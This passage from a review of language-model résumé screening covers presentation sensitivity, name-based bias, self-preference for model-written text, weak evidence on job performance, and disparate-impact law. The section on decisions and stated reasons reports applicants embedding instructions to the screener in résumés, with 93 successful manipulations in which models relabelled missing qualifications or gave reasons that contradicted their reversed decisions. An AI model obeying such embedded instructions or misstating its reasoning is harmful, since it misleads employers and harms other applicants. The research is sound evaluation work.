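| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

A good screener would also have low yes-or-no figures for additions, because the baseline résumé already met every requirement and should be shortlisted with or without extras. The results for removals are more worrying. Nemotron-3-Ultra became less likely to shortlist the weakened résumé in only two of the 14 jobs, even though three stated requirements were missing.

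The scores from 0 to 100 did best, partly because Roy and colleagues counted any movement in the right direction as enough, and a fine scale can show a movement of half a point. But some movements were large, such as MiniMax-M3's 12.5-point drop for the backend engineer in the first section.

Rubrics, which ask about each qualification separately, had a different weakness. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected removed ones at rates ranging from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A model may infer that a backend engineer knows SQL even when the résumé no longer mentions it. This inference is reasonable, but it is a poor basis for judging whether the résumé provides evidence of the skill.

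The models also weighted the requirements differently. Removing the evidence of SQL and relational databases from a mid-level backend engineer's résumé lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points and Nemotron-3-Ultra's by four. Removing the evidence of automated testing, another requirement, slightly raised the scores from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra.

### Standards that differ between questions and models

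The same model can give conflicting judgements when it is asked for its decision in a different way. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cut-off score that best separates its "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers, but these cut-offs fit some models much better than others. Balanced accuracy measures this fit by averaging the share of "shortlist" answers that score at or above the cut-off and the share of "reject" answers that score below it.

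| Model | Best cut-off | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 53 | 91.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73 | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73 | 79.9% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, even the best cut-off disagrees with about a fifth of the yes-or-no answers on this measure, so some applicants would pass or fail depending only on which question the employer asked. A good match doesn't make the cut-off sensible, since Nemotron-3-Ultra has the best match but was the least likely to reject a weakened résumé.

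Different models often reach different decisions about the same person. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models gave different final judgements on 39% of résumés, and two of them scored more strictly than the third. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in strictness. The nine models that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked candidates very similarly from their CVs, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 4.4 out of 10. The candidate pools deliberately combined a stronger and a weaker half, which makes agreement on ranking easier. Still, switching models would probably disrupt an employer who uses a fixed cut-off score more than one who picks the highest-ranked candidates.

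### Names and individual scores

Caste-associated surnames had no significant effect on average in Roy and colleagues' tests, but some individual scores differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, though both had scored 85 with the full qualifications. The researchers linked the surname Nadar to castes and tribes that India's constitution protects. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a legal résumé 23 points higher under a surname linked to these protected groups.

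The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and some of the gaps may be random variation between runs. But a 23-point gap would decide most applications, whatever its cause.

A parallel test used names associated with five racial and ethnic groups. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 between groups defined by ethnicity and gender. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Roy and colleagues therefore understate this model's bias when their summary reports little or no bias in any of the models.

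### Layout and wording

Applicants with the same qualifications also present them differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictitious candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They wrote a plain, bulleted version of each résumé and four edited versions. An automatic check rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a relevant skill.

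Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same job. A pair flipped if its result changed when both résumés received the same kind of edit. Overall flip rates ranged from 28.5% for Llama-3.2-3B to 45.6% for Gemma-2-2B. The paper breaks the rate down by type of edit only for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Edit | What changed | Flip rate |
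|---|---|---|
| Layout | Simulated file-conversion errors and some jumbled lines | 47.2% |
| AI polish | Smoother tone and wording | 40.4% |
| Structure | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | 38.0% |
| Verbosity | Repetitive summary language | 25.2% |

These rates are high, but many of the flips may be minor. Six candidates form 15 pairs, and in three of those pairs both candidates are at the same level. For those pairs, a change from a tie to a one-point lead counts as a flip, even though neither candidate is better qualified. If every such pair flipped, they would account for about 20 percentage points of the flip rate, and the models would still have flipped on roughly 11% to 32% of the pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. A flip can also correct an earlier mistake.

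Chen and Xiao don't report how often the results changed when a model rescored the unedited résumés, so some flips may be random. The models are also much smaller than today's leading models, and larger ones may handle untidy text better. Using each model's proper chat format lowered Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate from 35.7% to 29.6% but raised Gemma-2-2B's from 36.3% to 45.6%.

Two simple keyword-matching formulas had flip rates of only 4% and 5%. The edits mostly kept the relevant phrases, so these rates are weak evidence of how such formulas handle real résumés, where applicants choose their own words. An employer can remove part of the problem by collecting applications through a form that gives them all the same layout.

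In their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the employer's rating instruction in two ways. The mean rating changed little, rising from 3.18 to at most 3.26 out of 5. Individual ratings could have risen or fallen by more than that.

### Applications written by language models

Many applicants now use AI to polish their résumés, and a screening model may prefer the style of text it would have written itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

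After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features of the text, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in five of the larger models. Self-preference is the rate at which a model picked its own summary minus the rate at which it picked the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, picked its own about 91 times in 100. The smallest model showed no self-preference. The three models that the researchers checked against human ratings still preferred their own summaries even when people thought the human one was better.

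Much of the "self-preference" effect could be a general preference for model-written prose. When the choice was between two models' summaries, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations, each time choosing four applicants from five with human-written summaries and five with model-written ones. They report that applicants who used the screener's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. However, the main experiment showed the models only the summaries, the part of a résumé where style matters most.

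Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the preference from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3. A majority vote with two very small models reduced it more, to 30% and 23%. Much of that reduction could come from added randomness. Two extra voters choosing at random would halve any preference, taking GPT-4o's from 82% to 41%, but they would also halve the screener's preference for better candidates. Xu and colleagues don't report whether the vote made the choices less accurate.

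The follow-up by Pagan and colleagues suggests that the effect is much smaller when the screener can read the whole CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, they scored the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.45 points above the average writer. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writer was 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically none.

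Small differences can still affect people near the cut-off. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. This difference pushed an average of 1.8 more strong candidates out of the top 25, in addition to the two or so who dropped out even when everyone used the same model. Pagan and colleagues attribute those two to scoring noise, but they compared rankings with and without letters, so the letters' content may also have played a part.

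The screeners mostly rewarded measurable features of style, above all how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. A model therefore doesn't have to recognise its own writing to favour it. The study included no human-written letters, so it can't show how much writing without AI hurts an applicant when the screener has the full CV.

### Decisions and stated reasons

A screener's explanation can also be inconsistent with its decision. Applicants sometimes write instructions to the screener in their résumés, and unauthorised staff may ask it to make an exception. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 ordinary assessments with assessments of the same résumés after someone had tried to change the result in one of these ways.

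In all 93 cases where the attempt succeeded, the new assessment had a problem that the ordinary one did not. Sometimes the model relabelled a missing qualification as present, and sometimes it reversed the decision but kept reasons that supported the old one. Such problems are almost inevitable, because if the résumé hasn't changed and the original assessment was sound, a reversed decision has to conflict with either the evidence or the reasons.

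In the other 2,098 cases, which are more informative, the decision stayed the same and only eight assessments (0.4%) developed a new problem, such as marking a qualification as missing while citing evidence for it. That is a much better record than Roy and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that decisions and justifications "often diverge". But the count leaves out problems that were already present in the ordinary assessments. An employer who keeps the reasons as a record should therefore check a sample of them against the résumés, including cases where nobody tried to interfere.

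## Whether the judgements pick better candidates

A claim that a language model picks good candidates can mean that it follows the job's stated requirements, agrees with human recruiters, or predicts who will do the job well. A model can do some of these without the others. Suppose an advertisement asks for ten years of experience, so recruiters reject everyone with less, but people with four years would do the job equally well. A model that rejects everyone with less than ten years follows the requirement and agrees with the recruiters, but it does not predict who will do the job well.

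Most research compares models' judgements with stated job requirements or with recruiters' judgements, because both are fairly easy to obtain. Employers presumably care most about job performance, but there is very little evidence on whether the models' judgements predict it.

### Following the stated requirements

Castleman and colleagues ran a large qualification test, which checks whether a model picks the résumé that lists strictly more of the job's stated qualifications. The test rests on two axioms that any valid screener should satisfy:

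- Strict preference: if candidate A has every relevant qualification that candidate B has, and at least one more, the screener should choose A.
- Indifference: if A and B have exactly the same relevant qualifications, the screener should treat them as equal, whatever their names, hobbies or other irrelevant details.

To build the résumés, the researchers collected 186 advertisements for 25 job titles, mostly in technology and sales, from the recruiting platform Greenhouse. A language model sorted each job's qualifications into required and preferred, then wrote a base résumé. As in Roy and colleagues' study, it made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. For equal pairs, it reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications, and the researchers gave the two copies different identity cues. Gemini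 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each produced a set of résumés, in case models favour their own writing.

Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared the pairs in random order and could pick a résumé or abstain. The table shows how often they picked the better one. In each range, the lower figure is for résumés written by Claude and the higher is for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
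|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

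The test counts an abstention as an error, and Llama 3.3 70B mostly abstained when the candidates were one qualification apart. Its score on those pairs was therefore no better than the 50% expected from picking at random without ever abstaining. In software engineering jobs, averaged over all three levels of difficulty, it picked the better candidate 72% of the time, abstained 26% of the time and picked the worse one about 2% of the time. When it made a choice, it was right about 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher on the same jobs (74%) but picked the worse candidate in about 14% of pairs. An employer who has a person review the abstentions would therefore be much better off with Llama 3.3 70B.

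For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, at least 84% of the errors were abstentions. Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because a wrong choice denies a qualified applicant the job, while an abstention only takes up some of the employer's time.

Some of the supposed errors may also be reasonable. In one pair, one résumé listed a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a candidate with enough experience wouldn't need one. In another pair, the stronger résumé differed only by a sentence about technical curiosity and a passion for new internet technologies, which a sensible recruiter might ignore. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors, but this check wouldn't necessarily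 remove such debatable cases.

The models' accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average on pairs built from real software engineers' résumés posted on Reddit. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 97% to 92% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%, and almost all of the additional errors were abstentions.

### Equal candidates

The two results have to be read together, because a model that always abstained would satisfy the indifference axiom perfectly but never satisfy strict preference. In software engineering, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both, picking the better candidate in at least 94% of unequal pairs and abstaining on at least 95% of pairs with the same qualifications. Gemma 3 12B picked the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs but abstained on only 37% of equal ones.

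The wording of the prompt can shift this balance considerably. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased the prompt by hand, Gemma's accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%, while its abstention rate on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. A different rewording reduced Claude Sonnet 4's abstention rate on equal pairs from 95% to 72%. The researchers describe their results as similar across prompts, which is roughly true of the averages but not of these two models.

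When the researchers made the models choose between equal candidates, most models picked White men least often, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences. When the models could abstain, those that rarely did so showed the largest gaps. For nurse practitioner jobs, GPT-4o mini picked the Black candidate in 42% of equal pairs and the White candidate in 21%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 37% and 14%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also picked women more often than men (31% against 17%). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always abstained, so they had few chances to favour anyone.

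These preferences varied by job. For wind turbine technicians, GPT-4o mini favoured women (49% against 33%) but only slightly favoured White candidates. The paper also reports that models picked White software engineers more often than Black ones when they could abstain. That finding is unreliable because the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures, which is probably a copying error.

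The strength of the identity cue also mattered. Across models, names alone made little difference, with candidates from each of the four combinations of race and gender winning 10% to 12% of the equal pairs in which they appeared. When the group was clear from an award or organisation, White men won 14% and the other three groups won 22% to 25%.

### What a qualification test leaves out

Castleman and colleagues call accuracy on unequal pairs "criterion validity". Psychologists who study hiring use that term for a correlation with an outcome, usually job performance. The qualification test involves no such outcome. It relies on the qualifications listed in the advertisement, some of which may not help anyone do the job.

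The test also can't show whether a model's implicit weights are right. The better candidate in each pair has every qualification the other has, so a decisive model should pass as long as it gives each listed qualification some positive weight. It would pass whether it valued a year of experience four times as much as a year of education or only a quarter as much. Real shortlisting mostly involves trade-offs, such as choosing between a candidate with better grades and one with a longer career, and the axioms don't cover those.

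Nobody appears to have run this test on the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better than those in the table. But Roy and colleagues found order effects in recent open models, so newer models aren't automatically reliable. Smaller models may not improve much on older software. Of the six that Chen and Xiao tested, only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B clearly beat two simple keyword-matching formulas on the paper's measure of validity. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity but was still sensitive to presentation.

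### Agreement with recruiters' past decisions

Employers record whom they interview and hire, so past decisions are a convenient yardstick for models' judgements. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. They removed names and other personal details, then used nine general-purpose models and a commercial product called Match Score to rate each candidate's fit for the job.

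All four authors work for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score, and they warn employers against relying on general-purpose models without extensive safeguards. They compared the systems by AUC, the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Match Score reached 0.85, while the general-purpose models ranged from 0.74 to 0.77.

Part of this lead is to be expected, because Eightfold trained Match Score on earlier hiring data to predict much the same kind of outcome that the test measured, whereas the general-purpose models had only a prompt. The researchers did keep the test data out of Match Score's training. A potentially more serious problem is that the candidates came from Eightfold's own bias-audit data, and the paper doesn't report whether recruiters saw a Match Score before deciding whom to interview. If they did, the score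 helped to produce the outcomes that it then predicted.

Match Score's lead also nearly disappears on the paper's F1 measure, which combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who were selected. With the cut-off at each system's median score, F1 was 0.753 for Match Score and 0.749 for GPT-4.1. By this measure, an employer who wanted to keep about half the applicants would have gained little from the specialised product.

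Anzenberg and colleagues also report that Match Score selected racial groups at more equal rates than the general-purpose models did. They measured this with the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Match Score's lowest ratio for race was 0.957, while theirs ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. But these were real applicants, so differences in qualifications may explain some of the gaps. The lowest ratio can also reflect one small group. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, while its selection rates for White and Black applicants were much closer, at 68.5% and 65.9%.

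Past hiring decisions would be a weak standard for judging a model even if nobody had a commercial interest in the result. They include recruiters' prejudices and mistakes, so a model that repeats them can score higher than one that doesn't. This standard also counts rejected applicants as poor candidates, though nobody knows how they would have performed.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers can instead ask people to rate résumés for a study, as Vaishampayan and colleagues did when they compared GPT-4 with trained students. This avoids some of the problems with hiring records, but the raters still make errors, which can be mistaken for the model's.

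*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared human ratings of how well résumés fit jobs with models' estimates, and examined 190 pairs of models. When one model rated a résumé higher than people did, other models tended to do so too. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65.

The correlation between two models' deviations may partly reflect mistakes that both models make. Errors by the human rater can also raise it, because each deviation is a model's rating minus the same human rating. If a tired rater gives a strong résumé a low score, every accurate model will appear to overrate it. If human error accounted for half the variance in each model's deviations, the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models' own errors were unrelated.

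Agreement with people also says surprisingly little about performance. If *a* is the correlation between a model's scores and recruiters' ratings, and *b* is the correlation between those ratings and performance, then the model's own correlation with performance must lie in the range

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

When the model's judgements correlate with the recruiters' at 0.5 (*a*) and the recruiters' judgements correlate with job performance at 0.2 (*b*), the model's correlation with performance can be anywhere from −0.75 to 0.95. Raising *a* to 0.9 narrows the range to −0.25 to 0.61. The extremes are unrealistic, but the model could be noticeably better or worse than the recruiters at predicting performance, and you couldn't tell which from their agreement alone. A model that copied the recruiters perfectly would have a correlation with performance of exactly 0.2.

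### How well experience and education predict performance

Predictive validity is how well a screening judgement correlates with later job performance. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly using supervisors' ratings to measure performance.

The best evidence on experience is *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which combined 81 samples of workers and covered only experience gained before they joined their current organisation. This experience had a correlation of 0.06 with job performance, based on 44 samples and 11,785 workers. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation to just 0.07. Prehire experience had a correlation of 0.11 with performance in training and zero with whether people left.

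A widely cited 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave a higher correlation for experience, 0.18, because it used data on how long people had been in their current job. Someone who has done a job for five years has learned how that employer works, which a new recruit from elsewhere has not. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, replaced the 0.18 with Van Iddekinge and colleagues' 0.07.

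They also revised the estimates for other selection methods. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random people performs better, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Selection method | Correlation with performance | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
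| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Relevant experience before hiring | 0.07 | 52% |

These correlations already allow for noise in supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so Sackett and colleagues usually assumed a reliability of 0.60 and divided the raw correlation by the square root of 0.60, which raises it by 29%. Earlier researchers had often made a second upward adjustment because employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues argue that this adjustment was usually far too large, since about 80% of the studies tested people whom the employer had hired on some other basis. Removing it is the main reason the estimate for cognitive ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

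The 1998 summary gave a correlation of 0.10 for years of education, but Sackett and colleagues could not re-evaluate it because the original source reported too little information. Grades may be more useful than years of education. In an article for LSE Business Review, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors list college grades among the relatively better predictors of performance, along with structured interviews and cognitive ability tests. They suggest that experience predicts poorly because employers measure its quantity, such as years in a job, and not its quality.

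### Comparing this with the models' weights

The heavy weight that models give to experience looks hard to justify on this evidence. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, one more year of experience counted for about as much as one standard deviation of GPA. If applicants' experience has a standard deviation of four years, the models weight a standard deviation of experience roughly three to four and a half times as heavily as a standard deviation of GPA. The research on performance suggests that grades should, if anything, count for more than experience.

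However, the meta-analysis only covers people whom employers hired, which could hide some of the value of experience. Employers usually hire applicants with little experience only if they are good in some other way. Suppose experience and skill are unrelated among applicants, and performance has a correlation of 0.2 with experience and 0.4 with skill. If an employer weights the two equally and hires the top fifth of applicants, the correlation between experience and performance among those hired falls to about −0.05, because the less experienced recruits tend to be more skilled.

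The real understatement is probably much smaller. Experience varies 22% less among recruits than among applicants in this example, but it varied only about 5% less in the three studies that reported the necessary figures. Employers may select less strongly on experience than the example assumes, though three studies are limited evidence.

The result is also weak evidence about applicants who have no relevant experience for a job that needs it, since employers rarely hire them. Gemini gave freelancers a large penalty for falling below the client's minimum experience and almost no credit for exceeding it, which is therefore easier to defend than a steady reward for every extra year. Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, although few studies covered this.

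A model that rewards experience may reflect what employers ask for. According to the LSE article, over 80% of online job advertisements in one analysis required or preferred experience, including many for entry-level jobs. Such a model could pass a qualification test and match recruiters' judgements while relying on experience, which barely predicts performance.

### The missing field evidence

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing a language model's scores for real applicants' résumés with their later job performance. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, review 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and warn that better results on past recruitment data don't prove better hiring or better job performance. The lack of evidence predates language models. Castleman and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation which found that only one of 18 companies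 selling algorithmic hiring assessments had published validation studies. In a follow-up article, Sackett and colleagues write that they still lack the evidence to compare newer AI-based methods with traditional ones.

A proper study would have a model score every applicant, hide the scores from the recruiters and measure performance a year or so later. It would still lack performance data for the people the recruiters rejected, unless the employer agreed to hire some applicants at random. An employer would also need data on about 780 recruits to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between scores and performance at the usual 5% significance level, or about 190 recruits for a correlation of 0.2. Most employers could never tell from their own data whether a screener slightly improves their hiring.

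A 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, found that when managers made exceptions to a job test's recommendations, the employees tended to leave sooner. This suggests that human judgement doesn't always improve on a mechanical recommendation, but the recommendations came from a test, not from a model reading résumés.

The closest field experiments with language models concern interviews. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers at a recruitment platform compared candidates shortlisted using a report from an AI interview with candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. Final-round interviewers did not know which method had selected each candidate. The AI-interview group passed the final round more often, by 17.5 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. The standard errors were 8.5 and 11.8 points, so the real benefit could be much smaller,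 and the second result is not statistically significant on its own.

The AI interview was most informative for junior candidates. Adding its ratings to the usual information about candidates raised AUC by 0.18 for them and by 0.08 for others, which suggests that a junior applicant's résumé leaves out much of what interviewers look for. But 75% of invited candidates did not complete the interview, and passing a human interview is not the same as performing well in the job. Zhao and Wei also discuss a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel that followed applicants as far as job starts and retention, but it also tested AI interviews, not résumé screening.

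### When a signal becomes cheap to produce

A screener with good predictive validity could lose it if applicants change how they apply. A signal in Spence's model works only because it is harder for less productive workers to acquire. Tailoring an application used to take time, and may have been easier or more worthwhile for people who suited the job. Anyone can now do it in seconds with a language model.

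In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply for short jobs with a written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. They had a language model rate each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the task and avoided boilerplate. If a proposal was nearly identical to another by the same person, they set its scores for customisation to zero. To estimate effort, they measured the time between a freelancer opening the job post and submitting the application.

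Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Better proposals reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for a better proposal fell sharply. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones tended to reflect less effort. Proposals also stopped predicting whether the person hired would complete the job.

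Galdin and Silbert then built an economic model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. They estimated a correlation of 0.55 between a proposal's score and the freelancer's ability. Squaring this gives a signal reliability of about 0.30. The other things employers could see, such as reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers who lost the information in proposals would therefore have little else to judge ability by.

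To estimate the consequences, the researchers simulated the same market without proposals:

- The most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often.
- The least able fifth were hired 14% more often.
- Average wages fell by 5%, and the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 1.5%.

Part of the shift occurred because more able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers could compare little besides bids. Employers were barely affected in the simulation because lower wages roughly made up for the less able recruits.

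The simulation assumes that proposals lose all their value and that nothing else changes, so it doesn't measure what language models did to the market. In the real data, the job completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level. That could mean the people hired were about as able as before, or that AI tools helped less able programmers finish their work.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from an online freelance platform, likewise finds that cover letters became less informative, but it finds no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Galdin and Silbert's simulation mostly changes who gets hired, and a market can fill the same number of jobs with less able people. The simulation's predicted 5% fall in wages is a clearer difference, though a fall of that size may be hard to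 detect while so much else is changing.

A freelance proposal is mostly prose, while a résumé also lists degrees and jobs that an employer can check. Language models therefore probably reduce the value of a résumé's wording more than that of its facts. A screener that still rewards good wording will then give it too much weight. If a signal's reliability falls from 0.30 to 0.05, an employer should count 1 point of an applicant's 20-point lead instead of 6. Screeners may also add noise, since Pagan and colleagues found that they favour letters written by certain models regardless of the candidate's quality.

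Applicants can also exaggerate the facts, and a screener that weights experience heavily gives them a reason to. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested whether language models can infer true seniority from résumés that overstate experience. The models picked up subtle cues in the wording that a simpler word-counting method often missed. But the most difficult résumés in the test were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well a model would catch exaggeration by real applicants, especially those who use another model to make it sound plausible. Checking employment dates with a previous employer would be more reliable, but it takes too long for every applicant.

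## What audits and the law test

American employers generally don't have to prove that a screening method picks better workers. They may choose badly as long as they don't discriminate, and they have to defend the method only in certain circumstances.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral, such as a minimum height requirement, disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

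In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what applicants must show for each of the two claims. For disparate treatment, they must show that the employer intended to discriminate, not just that it knew a policy would hurt a group. For disparate impact, they must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disparity.

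If applicants prove a disparate impact by race or sex, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The employer's burden is lighter in age cases, where it can defend the practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Disability law can require the employer to justify a criterion as job-related when it screens out a single disabled person, even without group statistics.

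Predictive validity therefore matters in law mainly after someone has shown a disparity. Suppose a screener rejects women more often than men because women have fewer years of experience on average. The employer would have to justify the weight given to experience, and the correlation of 0.07 between relevant prior experience and performance would be little help.

A correspondence audit doesn't clearly test for either disparate treatment or disparate impact. It can show that a name changed the outcome, which looks like disparate treatment, but it is unclear whose intention counts when a model has learned a preference that neither its developer nor the employer wanted. It also uses invented or edited applications, so it doesn't measure the disparity among an employer's real applicants.

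The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles employment complaints, moved to close those that relied on disparate impact alone. Applicants can still sue on this basis because an executive order can't repeal a statute, and some were doing so in late 2026. States can also enforce their own laws. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

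### What an impact ratio catches and misses

The usual first check for disparate impact is the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. If an employer shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.7, which is below the threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

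Most of the preferences that audits have found in language models would pass the four-fifths rule, which compares groups' selection rates and flags a ratio below 0.8. Wang and colleagues found 13% higher odds for women, which corresponds to a ratio of men's to women's rates of about 47/53, or 0.89. The racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among large American employers would also pass, with a ratio of about 0.91, although their experiment was strong evidence of discrimination. Passing is no defence to a claim of disparate treatment, because the law forbids an employer from rejecting even a few people for their race.

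The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose two groups of the same size have scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is 0.1 standard deviations higher.

| Share of all applicants selected | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.81 |
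| 1% | 1.13% | 0.87% | 0.77 |

The same screener passes at an employer that interviews half its applicants and fails at one that interviews 1%. The result changes from pass to fail when the employer interviews about 3%.

The ratio also varies more by chance when an employer is selective. If an employer picks 20 people at random from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a split of 11 to 9 gives a ratio of 0.82, but 12 to 8 gives 0.67. That employer would fail the guideline about half the time.

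A ratio of exactly 1 can hide problems. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a screener that marks women down could still select both at the same rate. Pooling different jobs can also hide a gap. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women for one job, and the reverse for another with the same number of applicants, the pooled ratio is 1 but the ratio for each job is 0.67. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out particular groups.

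The ratio can also miss differential returns. The invented screener gave men 40 points plus 4 for each year of experience, and women 50 points plus 2 for each year. At a cut-off of 60, both need five years. If experience is spread evenly between zero and ten years in each group, half of the men and half of the women pass, and the ratio is 1. At a cut-off of 65, 37.5% of men pass but only 25% of women, a ratio of 0.67. An audit at a cut-off of 60 would not detect the disparity at 65.

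A good ratio is also not evidence of predictive validity. An employer who tossed a coin for each of many applicants would get a ratio close to 1 but learn nothing about who could do the job.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known law requiring such audits is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties for employers who use a covered tool in hiring or promotion:

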